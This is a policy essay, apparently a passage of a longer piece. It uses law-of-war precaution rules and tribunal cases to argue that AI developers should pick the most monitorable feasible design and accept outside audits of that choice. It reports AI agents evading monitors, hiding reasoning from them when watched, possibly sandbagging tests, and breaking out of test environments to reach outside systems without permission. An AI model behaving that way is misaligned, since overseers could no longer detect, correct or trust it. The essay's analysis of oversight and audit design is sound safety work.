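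Fewer flags from a monitor could mean either better conduct or weaker monitoring. OpenAI has some evidence for better conduct. Tomek Korbak, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, said that monitors that read both actions and reasoning still worked reliably. But Astra sometimes evaded the internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming on tests.

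UK AISI had little time and could not complete its tests of how monitorable Astra was as an agent. Quéguiner describes a similar problem in Iraq in 2003, where American forces reportedly assessed civilian harm fairly well for targets they had planned to attack, but often poorly for targets that appeared suddenly. A commander who waits may lose such a target, but a developer sets its own release date, so it has much less excuse for deciding before the tests are finished.

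In Astra's system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that the company has not said what the limit is. This is a serious weakness, because a company can move an unstated limit without anyone noticing. The intention seems to extend beyond this model. According to *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, a summary of a long essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, the company will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to, but cannot solve the problem alone.

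### Stopping what has already begun

Under Article 57(2)(b), soldiers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Quéguiner illustrates this with a NATO operation against Yugoslavia on 14 April 1999. NATO had carried out a series of strikes on a convoy it believed was military when its planners began to have doubts, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. NATO suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, more stable aircraft to look. After hearing that the convoy included civilian vehicles as well as military ones, it cancelled all further strikes.

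The planners stopped because something looked odd, before they had proof of a mistake. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that they might still be liable for not having these doubts before the first strikes. In May 2026, by contrast, OpenAI let an evaluation continue after a team had seen an agent on the internet without permission. Under a duty like Article 57(2)(b), that sighting would have been enough reason to suspend the evaluation while somebody checked.

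The duty binds the people who carry out an attack as well as those who plan it. Quéguiner imagines a tank driver who has been ordered to fire at a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver must at least hold fire until they can leave, or ask for confirmation of the order. The equivalent at a developer would be a night-shift reviewer who can pause an agent without first finding a manager.

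Monitorability could fall after release even if nobody retrains the model. Customers may choose shorter reasoning to save money, which leaves the monitor less to read. The model may also receive new information, such as the fact that it is being monitored. OpenAI found that when Astra knew a monitor was reading its chain of thought and was attempting something bad, it could shorten that chain disproportionately. Or the developer may discover that its earlier tests were too easy.

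A developer can decide in advance what would make it suspend an agent. Suppose the agent attempts ten harmful acts a year, the developer stops every act its monitor catches, and the ceiling allows two to get through. The monitor then has to catch at least 80% of them. If it caught 90% at release but only 70% in new tests, the number getting through has risen from one to three a year. The developer should then suspend the agent, or at least remove its access to anything it could damage, until that number is back within the ceiling.

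Suspending an AI system can also hurt people who rely on it, so a developer should keep an older model ready to take over. Some releases are irreversible. In another story from the 1999 campaign, a NATO pilot launched a guided weapon, noticed a church near the target, and steered the weapon into some woods. A developer has no such option after publishing a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, so it has to be confident about the ceiling beforehand.

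Governments are starting to consider such powers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies.

### Soldiers may kill and companies may not

An attacker who stays below the ceiling may lawfully kill civilians. No company has that permission, so a developer that adopted the attacker's rules might seem to be giving itself permission to kill.

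Sari recounts a similar worry about war at the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I, where several states opposed the proportionality rule because it would in effect permit attacks that killed civilians. Others replied that a total ban on such attacks was unrealistic where civilians and military targets were close together. An ICRC representative defended the limited rule by arguing that armies could actually observe it. The states accepted the rule once they agreed to tie it to the precautions in Article 57.

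The permission is therefore partly a practical concession. Sari argues that states are unlikely to respect rules that would make them lose a war, so a law that demanded too much would protect fewer people. By contrast, a developer that obeys a strict rule may lose its market but does not risk invasion. A government can also enforce rules against a company far more easily than the world can enforce them against a state at war.

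The best reply is to apply the duty to AI developers without the permission to kill that accompanies it in war. If people whom the law allows to kill must still look for a less harmful way, people without that permission must do at least as much. Whether a developer may impose the remaining risk is a separate question, and the limit on that risk should be lower than an army's because the concession to armies does not apply to developers.

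A regulator could answer that question publicly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A public body is a better source of permission than a developer's own judgement, although the people at risk would still not have agreed individually.

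### Private gain

Military advantage belongs to a state that at least claims to act for its people, while part of a developer's gain goes to its owners. The law also counts the military advantage of an aggressor, whose victory might benefit hardly anyone, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. But the law applies the same rules to both sides so that both have a reason to follow them, which is not a reason to count a company's profit in the same way.

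Counting profit as a benefit can change whether an agent passes. Suppose an agent earns its developer $200 million, gives customers $150 million of value beyond what they pay, and causes $250 million of outside harm. With k at 1, the agent passes if profit counts and fails if it does not. The developer can point out that its investors are also people, and that overall people are $100 million better off.

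But outsiders are $250 million worse off and get no share of the gain. If the developer compensated them in full, it would still have $100 million to divide with its customers, and the objection to counting profit would mostly disappear. If it will not pay, it should not use its profit to justify their losses. Compensation can make up for stolen money or damaged files, but not for deaths.

### Taking the AI race as given

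The rules on how to fight a war apply whether or not the war should have started. A developer that adopts similar rules could therefore take every feasible precaution while building something that nobody should be building yet.

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* offers a partial reply by looking at what states owe before fighting begins. A state has to test an AI-enabled weapon rigorously before deploying it, and compare it with alternatives that use less AI or none. It must also avoid developing the weapon in a way that frightens other states into deploying untested weapons. Scholars call it a security dilemma when one state's preparations make others feel less secure and they arm in response. AI makes this problem worse because a rival can see a tank but not the software inside it.

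Much the same could have happened in September 2026. Outsiders cannot see how many times a model loops, and the report about Astra made some people think that OpenAI had given up readable reasoning. Pachocki responded about four hours later, hoping to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The figure Pachocki gave for Astra's depth was a small example of what the weapons paper calls a confidence-building measure, an exchange of information that reduces suspicion. The paper also recommends that states agree on definitions, stop boasting of a decisive advantage and eventually allow some inspection.

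Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that disclosing technical methods helps others build more capable models, and the weapons paper acknowledges that sharing information could strengthen a state's adversaries. A developer can reduce these risks by publishing measurements, such as how much its model can do without writing, while keeping the method private.

These extra duties would make a race less dangerous, but they do not show that a company should take part. The weapons paper starts from the view that states may develop such weapons to protect their people. A developer that takes precautions would still need its own argument for building the next model.

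### Failures with no clear limit

Planners can count the houses within a given distance of a depot, but it is much harder to set a boundary around what an agent with internet access could affect. *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), from the office of US Representative Ted Lieu, says that OpenAI's models operated on the internet unchecked for four days during the Hugging Face incident. They targeted a customer of another AI company and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services.

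Testing also reveals little about rare disasters. If an agent fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 10,000 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the agent fails on fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000. At 100 million tasks a year, it could still fail 30,000 times, and one of those failures might do more damage than all the others together. OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

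This objection is the hardest to answer by comparing expected harms, because the estimate may leave out the most important outcome. But the law of war does not rely on weighing harms alone. Quéguiner notes that it forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. It also gives special protection to works such as dams and nuclear power stations, whose destruction could release forces nobody can control.

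A developer could follow the same approach. Weighing risks against benefits is reasonable for an agent that can reach only one company's test servers, because the developer can describe its worst failure and estimate the harm. If the developer cannot say how far a failure would spread, it should restrict the agent's access until it can. If no restriction is enough, it should not run the agent.

### When outsiders also benefit

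Outsiders may gain a good deal from AI, for instance through better medicine or cheaper software, whereas civilians beside a depot seldom gain anything from its destruction. A developer might argue that this difference entitles it to impose more risk than an attacker is entitled to impose.

Such benefits can justify having a system without justifying the riskier version. Suppose an agent is worth $100 a year to each outsider, who bears an expected loss of $3 if it uses latent reasoning and $1 if it uses written reasoning. Either version leaves the outsider better off, but written reasoning is better by $2. If written reasoning makes the service so expensive that the benefit falls to $95, however, the outsider gains $94 from the written version and $97 from the latent one, and has good reason to want the latent one.

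A developer may therefore count benefits to outsiders, provided it counts them for each design. The argument is weaker when the gains and losses fall on different people, such as when an agent empties one person's bank account and someone else gets cheaper software.

### Fixed rules that leave out feasibility

All these judgements leave a developer room to favour itself, and a fixed rule would leave less. In *Suspicious Minds*, published by the legal website *Lawfare* in November 2026, O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not give up scrutability to gain capability. They begin with that year's incidents, which include the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic agents that exploited flaws to run commands on outside servers, and a Google Gemini model that broke out of a third party's test environment and hacked several companies.

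Accountability is a separate reason for wanting readable systems. Under the earlier formula for outside harm, a readable chain of thought is valuable only if somebody stops a harmful act in time. But investigators may also need it afterwards to find out whether an agent misread its instructions, obeyed a malicious user or set out to deceive. Without that evidence, a victim may not know whom to sue.

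Taken literally, though, O'Keefe and Winter's rule could stop most progress. Better pretraining alone lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, so a developer that could never give up any monitorability would struggle to release a stronger model. *Astra is hard to monitor* rejects both a ban on every technique that reduces monitorability, however useful, and a requirement to use every technique that improves it, however burdensome. But it would accept a legal ban on a particular technique if developers would otherwise race to the bottom.

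Latent reasoning is the obvious candidate for a ban. Korbak would like the leading developers to commit to never training a large recurrent model. Hashim reports that some people see any step that might weaken monitoring as irreversible, because it damages the norm against trading monitorability for performance. A regulator could enforce a ban without knowing what developers would give up by using the safer design. However, the ban would need a threshold, because every model does some reasoning in its internal numbers. It also would not prevent losses of monitorability that come from better pretraining, and neither would a cap on computation.

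A minimum level of monitorability would cover every cause of decline, but whether an agent met it would depend on the monitor. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was good at evading monitors that read only its chain of thought, while monitors that saw its actions did much better, so it might meet the minimum with one kind of monitor and not the other. The minimum would also have to rise as agents became able to do more damage. If an agent attempts ten harmful acts a year, each doing one unit of damage, and the developer stops every act the monitor catches, a monitor that catches 90% allows one unit of damage a year. If each act did four units of damage, the monitor would have to catch 97.5% to keep the total the same.

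A cap on risk would limit the harm, for example to $50 million a year, regardless of how useful the system was. A developer could not get around it by exaggerating the benefits. But a cap could forbid a system that prevented far more harm than it caused. Enforcing it would also require estimates of rare failures that tests often miss.

The rules give different answers in cases that a regulator could easily meet.

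| Case | Duty to choose the least harmful feasible design | Ban on latent reasoning | Minimum monitorability | Cap on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two written designs meet every limit, and the safer one costs almost nothing extra | Requires the safer one | Allows either | Allows either | Allows either |
| Better pretraining makes a model much harder to monitor, with no loop | Allows it if no better design is feasible | Allows it | Forbids it below the minimum | Forbids it only if expected harm exceeds the cap |
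| A looped agent can reach nothing it could damage, and a written one would be too slow for the job | Allows it | Forbids it | Allows it if it is readable enough | Allows it |
| Every feasible design would probably cause a disaster | Allows the least harmful | Allows any written design | Allows any design that is readable enough | Forbids them all |

The cost of keeping a model monitorable, or "monitorability tax", also affects which rule companies would keep. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat this as a coordination problem. They consider voluntary agreements, national policies and international agreements, and argue that the right choice depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefits to society. A public promise may be enough while the tax is small. If readable reasoning became very expensive, a company would have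 a strong reason to break its promise, and a legal requirement with inspections would be safer. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building verification methods now, before they know how large the tax will be.

A regulator could set a cap on harm or a minimum standard that no claim about cost can override, and also require developers to choose the least harmful feasible design that meets it. With a cap alone, a company could treat any harm below the limit as permitted. States that opposed the proportionality rule feared that armies would reason in a similar way.

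## How to audit a claim that nothing safer was feasible

A developer that prefers a riskier design can always say that nothing safer was feasible. If nobody outside the company can check that claim, the duty will change very little. Armies can say the same about their attacks, and international courts have seldom ruled on such claims. Two cases, from Ethiopia and Croatia, show how hard it is to judge an attacker's choices afterwards.

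### The bombing of Mekele

On 5 June 1998, early in its war with Ethiopia, Eritrea sent four aircraft, one at a time, to attack the airport at Mekele in northern Ethiopia. Two dropped cluster bombs on the neighbourhood around the Ayder School, about seven kilometres from the airport. By Ethiopia's count, the bombs killed 53 civilians, 12 of them schoolchildren, and wounded 185.

After the war the two states took their claims to a tribunal in The Hague, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. Its *Partial Award* of April 2004 is a rare ruling that a state failed to take all feasible precautions. Eritrea admitted one of the two strikes, which it called an accident, and denied the other. The Commission found that both had happened, but did not believe that Eritrea had meant to hit the neighbourhood, because Eritrea had few aircraft and strong reasons to use them against Ethiopia's air force.

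The Commission judged the raid by Article 57. It accepted the airport as a target, did not question the choice of weapons, and even accepted the use of inexperienced crews, since Eritrea had hardly any others. But it objected to how the air force carried out the raid. Two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, and Eritrea had not taken proper steps to prevent a repeat.

Eritrea's investigation had consisted of asking one pilot, who said the bombs had hit their target. The air force's deputy commander did not question the other pilot or have either aircraft inspected. Eritrea also refused to identify the pilots to the Commission, which never learned why the bombs fell where they did. Because Eritrea had that information or could have obtained it, the Commission drew adverse inferences, meaning it counted the missing evidence against Eritrea.

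An AI auditor could do the same when a developer fails to produce its test results. The Commission, though, already had the two missed runs as evidence of carelessness, and the missing evidence reinforced it. The ruling also gives little guidance on choosing between options. Eritrea had told its pilots to approach from the west, with the sun behind them, which took them over crowded parts of the city. The Commission recorded this without discussing whether another route was feasible.

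### The 200-metre rule in the Gotovina case

In August 1995, Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns while retaking the Krajina region from Serb forces. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Gotovina in 2011. The judges had to decide whether the shelling was indiscriminate, which is a different question from whether Gotovina took feasible precautions. The case is relevant here because the judges tried to infer the attackers' intent from where the shells landed.

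ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* describes the trial judges' method for assessing shelling. If a shell landed within 200 metres of a lawful target, the judges assumed that the gunners had aimed at it. They treated any shell that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

The defence objected that only 5% of the shells had landed outside this range, tportal's *Gotovina defence* reports. The defence also said the trial judges had in effect made Gotovina prove that those shells were not aimed at civilians. A group of military experts told the court that armies had never used such a limit, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the trials.

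The appeal judges rejected the measure in November 2012, unanimously finding an error, according to the summary that the ICTY read out in court. The International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* quotes their reasoning that the trial judges had not linked the 200 metres to any evidence or explained how they arrived at the figure. A majority then overturned the findings on the shelling and acquitted Gotovina.

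An AI auditor could easily make the same mistake by announcing that any design with a monitorability score below 0.7 was careless. The developer would ask why the threshold was not 0.6, and the auditor would need evidence about harm to answer.

### Why findings against attackers are rare

The attacking army usually holds the evidence. In Mekele, Ethiopia could at least show that bombs had hit a neighbourhood far from any plausible target. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission required "clear and convincing" evidence, and it rejected Ethiopia's claims about artillery fire elsewhere because it could not relate the shelling to what the armies were doing at the time.

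Courts also defer to commanders, since the test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. Few judges have experience directing artillery, and a general can nearly always find other officers to say that the decision was normal.

Article 57 creates an even greater obstacle by not requiring anyone to record the options they rejected. The crater may look the same whether the commander compared three bombs or never considered a smaller one. Without a record, an investigator has to reconstruct the alternatives years later, and the army can reply that none of them was available that day.

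Prosecutors have little incentive to try, because the statute of the International Criminal Court contains no separate crime of failing to take precautions. It makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm.

AI developers have weaker excuses than military commanders. A company chooses an architecture over weeks or months, not under fire, and the work leaves computer records. The company will have commercial secrets to protect, but an auditor can read confidential documents without publishing them.

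### What AI auditors can see

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices and company equipment with access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like". The company says it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can instead read the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions.

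METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came out five days after that announcement, but under older and weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, but they thought the evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

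A second review shows that a public statement can be accurate and still mislead readers. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A developer could similarly report that a safer design "did not meet our capability requirement" when the design had missed it by a tenth of a point.

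OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the point independently |
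| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but within the one run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*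 (2026) also says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Two of OpenAI's conditions would especially hinder an audit of feasibility. A rejected design never becomes a released model, so an auditor on Transluce's terms could test it but not publish the results. And the best evidence of why the developer rejected it may come from its engineers, whose accounts Apollo cannot publish unless OpenAI confirms them or there is independent proof.

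The terms do include some protections, and readers will at least know where the gaps in the assessments are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests the company refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

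Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

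An audit of feasibility would need at least AAL-2, because the auditor has to know what else the company could have built. A determined company could still hide a promising design.

### Safety cases that depend on monitoring

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar form. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. One is that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misaligned behaviour. An appendix describes how the company monitors its internal use of the models.

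An argument that relies on reading a model's reasoning requires four conditions: the model must need to reason in order to do serious harm, the reasoning must appear somewhere the monitor can read it, the monitor must recognise it, and somebody must act in time. If each condition holds in 90% of the dangerous cases where the earlier ones hold, the argument covers only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of dangerous cases. OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess the claim that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, which corresponds to the second and third conditions.

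Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can audit such arguments yet. Developers do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a system is safe, but a weaker one to auditing feasibility, which also depends on ordinary facts such as whether the company tested a written design and what each task cost. The estimate of harm would remain uncertain, but the auditor could check much of the rest.

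Even a sound safety case would not settle whether the developer had done its duty, because it does not compare the chosen system with the alternatives.

### What the law makes developers record

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the published documents, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The full text would help an auditor, but the law does not require it to cover designs the developer rejected.

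The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. In it, they have to justify the decision to go ahead, describe how they made it, and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report also covers information that bears on whether safeguards work, and the code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example. Signatories have to keep records of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years.

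A developer could meet all these requirements without comparing designs. It could tell the AI Office that its model's reasoning had become harder to read, explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, and never mention that its engineers had a more readable version.

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, the three bills before Congress mainly deal with testing models and letting the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be well placed to read a record of rejected designs if another rule required the company to keep one.

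### A register of options

The audit would begin before the developer settles on an architecture or starts a large training run. The developer would list the designs it is considering in a register. For each one, it would estimate the capability, cost and harm to outsiders, say how close the technology is to being usable, and name the person with the authority to reject the design. The auditor would receive a dated copy, so the developer could not quietly rewrite its estimates after seeing the results.

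Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This is a reason to start the audit early. An auditor who arrives just before release will also be arriving months after the developer chose between written and latent reasoning.

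A developer could cheat, most obviously, by listing alternatives that were never serious options. If it wants to use a latent-reasoning model, it might compare that model only with last year's model and one too small for the job, then truthfully report that both were inadequate. The auditor should therefore have the right to add a serious alternative, which the developer must test unless it can show that the alternative has no prospect of working. One or two additions per decision would probably be enough, and an unlimited right would let an auditor delay a project indefinitely.

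The auditor would also compare the register with what engineers had proposed, which requires internal messages and interviews with staff the auditor chooses. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. If a team had built a promising readable prototype that the register omitted, the auditor should presume that the design was feasible until the developer showed otherwise, much as the Claims Commission drew inferences against Eritrea.

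An auditor that works with several developers may know that a rival already runs the design that a company calls impossible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Confidentiality would usually prevent the auditor from disclosing what the rival runs, but the auditor could add a similar design to the register and ask for a test.

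### The capability floor

If the developer intends to reject designs for being too weak, the register would record the minimum score, the test used to measure it, and who set the minimum and why. A developer can raise this minimum until only its preferred design qualifies.

The auditor can change the floor to see how much depends on it. In the earlier example, only the latent design meets a floor of 99. Lowering the floor to 97 would let the developer use the text design and halve the harm, so the developer would need a good reason to insist on the extra two points. If no other design came within 20 points of the floor, the floor's exact level would hardly matter and the auditor could move on.

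The best evidence of what a job requires is what customers already use. If they seldom complain about the current agent, the developer will struggle to justify a much higher floor. Some high floors are reasonable, though. A tool that looks for security flaws, for instance, may be of little use if it misses flaws that attackers' tools can find.

The auditor should also find out who set the floor and when. A floor that the sales team set after seeing the first results deserves less trust than one the product's designers set a year earlier.

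### Test results for the rejected designs

A developer can make a safer design look bad by neglecting it, so the register should record the staff time and computing power that went into each design and the results of failed attempts.

An auditor cannot expect developers to train every rejected design at full size, since one large run may be very expensive. Developers could train small versions at several sizes and check whether the gap between designs grows or shrinks as size increases. This is weaker evidence, because the gap may change direction at a size nobody tested. The auditor should report that uncertainty and not treat a small-scale result as proof.

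The auditor also needs the raw data. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". Nobody could have found this error from the summary alone. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but thought the report gave inadequate evidence for it.

Preparing data for an outsider can be useful in itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering records for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that its own search had missed. Those transcripts led the company to a fourth case of a model getting into outside systems without permission.

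### Reruns by the auditor

The auditor would then repeat some of the tests, because a developer might have chosen the easiest ones or reported its best attempt. A few repeats may not be enough to show whether the developer's figure is wrong. Suppose a developer says that its monitor catches 90% of harmful acts. If the auditor tries 20 and the monitor catches 16, or 80%, the claim could still be true, because a monitor with a true rate of 90% would catch 16 or fewer about 13% of the time. If the auditor tries 100 and the monitor catches 78, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a monitor with a true rate of 90% would catch 78 or fewer in less than one in a thousand such tests.

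Reruns can change the verdict on feasibility as well as the score. Suppose a regulator has set the multiple at three for the software-repair agent in the earlier example, so the developer must use written reasoning unless the loss would be more than three times the outside harm prevented. The developer reports a loss of $150 million a year and $40 million of harm prevented, a ratio of 3.75, and calls the design infeasible. The auditor finds that the model was writing far more than it needed to on easy repairs. A sensible limit on those tasks reduces the loss to $100 million and the ratio to 2.5. If the auditor confirms that the limit does not make the reasoning harder to monitor, the developer has to use written reasoning.

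A dishonest company could prepare a special version of the model for the auditor. The auditor can make this harder by choosing its own tests, drawing some of them from real tasks, and sampling from the systems that staff and customers use. These steps would not rule out a careful deception. Ruling one out would require the kind of assurance that Brundage and colleagues consider out of reach for now.

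### Who has to prove what

Sometimes the evidence will not settle the question. Suppose the auditor accepts the $100 million loss but can say only that written reasoning would prevent between $30 million and $60 million of harm. The ratio of loss to prevented harm could be from 1.7 to 3.3, so it may be above or below the limit of three. The developer must switch to written reasoning if it has to prove disproportion, as the proposed definition of feasibility requires, but can keep latent reasoning if the regulator has to prove that written reasoning is feasible.

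The burden of proof also affects what a developer tries to find out. A developer has a reason to leave the harm unmeasured if it benefits from doubt, and to run more tests if doubt counts against it.

Gotovina's lawyers complained that the burden of proof had shifted. That complaint is serious in a criminal trial because the defendant may go to prison, whereas a developer that fails an audit only has to change a design or delay a product.

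A company that wanted to evade the audit would probably hand over more documents than the auditor could read, perhaps 50,000 pages, and say that the proof was somewhere inside. To prevent this, the auditor would require the company to briefly state the few measurements on which its claim of infeasibility depends, and would test those. The auditor would count a missing result against the company only if the company had it or could reasonably have obtained it.

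### How far to defer to the developer

How far an auditor defers to the developer should depend on the kind of question. On matters of fact, such as what a test cost or whether anyone tried a second version, the auditor should reach its own conclusion, because it would add little if it accepted every plausible explanation. On matters of judgement, such as whether slower replies would drive away hospital customers, it should ask whether a competent developer could reasonably have taken the same view at the time. An auditor who remade every such decision would end up running the company.

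The auditor's report should separate questions of fact from matters of judgement, because developers will be tempted to present the first as the second. "Our engineers believed the written design would not scale" is worded as an opinion, but whether the engineers had tested the design is a question of fact. The auditor should also defer less to a developer that departed from numbers it had set in advance. A developer that registered a minimum score of 95 and later rejected a design that scored 96 has more to explain than one that kept to its plan.

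The auditor should also give the evidence behind its own conclusions, such as that a gap in effort is unfair or a floor is inflated, so that the developer can challenge them. The trial judges in the Gotovina case failed to do this for the 200-metre margin of error they applied to artillery fire.

Deference is more dangerous when the auditor depends on the company. OpenAI had to approve the Transluce employees who would work on its premises, and it decides whether to grant further access. Some screening is reasonable, since these employees will see valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also propose an official body to oversee auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

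### What the public gets to read

A developer can accept an honest audit and then redact the most important part. The developer may have a good reason, because the details of an architecture are valuable and a rival could copy them. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a legitimate secret or hides something embarrassing.

One way to deal with this is to have a reviewer check the redactions, as METR (2026) did with all five in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage. METR thought four were appropriately labelled as intellectual property or commercially sensitive, suggested a more accurate label for the fifth, and judged that publishing the passages would not have helped the public much. Under its later agreement for the research review, METR could also disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

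Even with these statements, the public still has to trust the auditor. In November 2026 the chair of a committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions in METR's report on AI research at the company. White (2026), Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, replied in December that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not give the MPs the full report, and White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

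An audit of feasibility could avoid some of this conflict by fixing in advance what a company may not redact. The public version would describe each rejected design in general terms, such as "written reasoning, same size of model". It would give the difference in capability, cost and estimated harm, the reason for rejection, and the auditor's verdict. A competitor could not learn from this how to build the chosen model. A regulator should receive the complete version. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the developer's own foundation, but that committee is not a substitute for someone who can order a change.

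If exact figures would reveal too much, the company could publish a range, provided readers could still tell whether the loss in capability was within the tolerance. If the tolerance was 3 points, they couldn't tell from "between 1 and 20 points less capable".

### When the decision reopens

A claim that nothing safer was feasible can become false within months. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one stops being true.

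For a choice between oversight designs, the developer and auditor could agree on events such as these:

- The cost of the safer design falls below a stated figure, or a competitor releases a comparable product that uses it.
- The chosen model becomes able to solve much harder problems without writing anything down.
- The monitor's catch rate, or the share of alarms that staff answer in time, drops below the level in the audit.
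- The agent gains access to something new that it could damage, such as a payment system.
- A serious incident shows that the original estimate of harm was too low.

A company could avoid reopening the decision by calling a new model an "update", or by agreeing only to vague conditions such as "a material change in risk". To prevent this, each event that reopens the decision should be tied to a number that the auditor measures itself, whatever the company calls the product. The finding should also expire on a fixed date, perhaps after six months, so that a company that stops measuring can't keep relying on it.

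Reopening the decision would not always require replacing the model. If a rival proves that written reasoning works at a reasonable price, a developer may need a year to train its own version. The auditor could set a deadline for that and, in the meantime, require the developer to restrict what the current agent can access.
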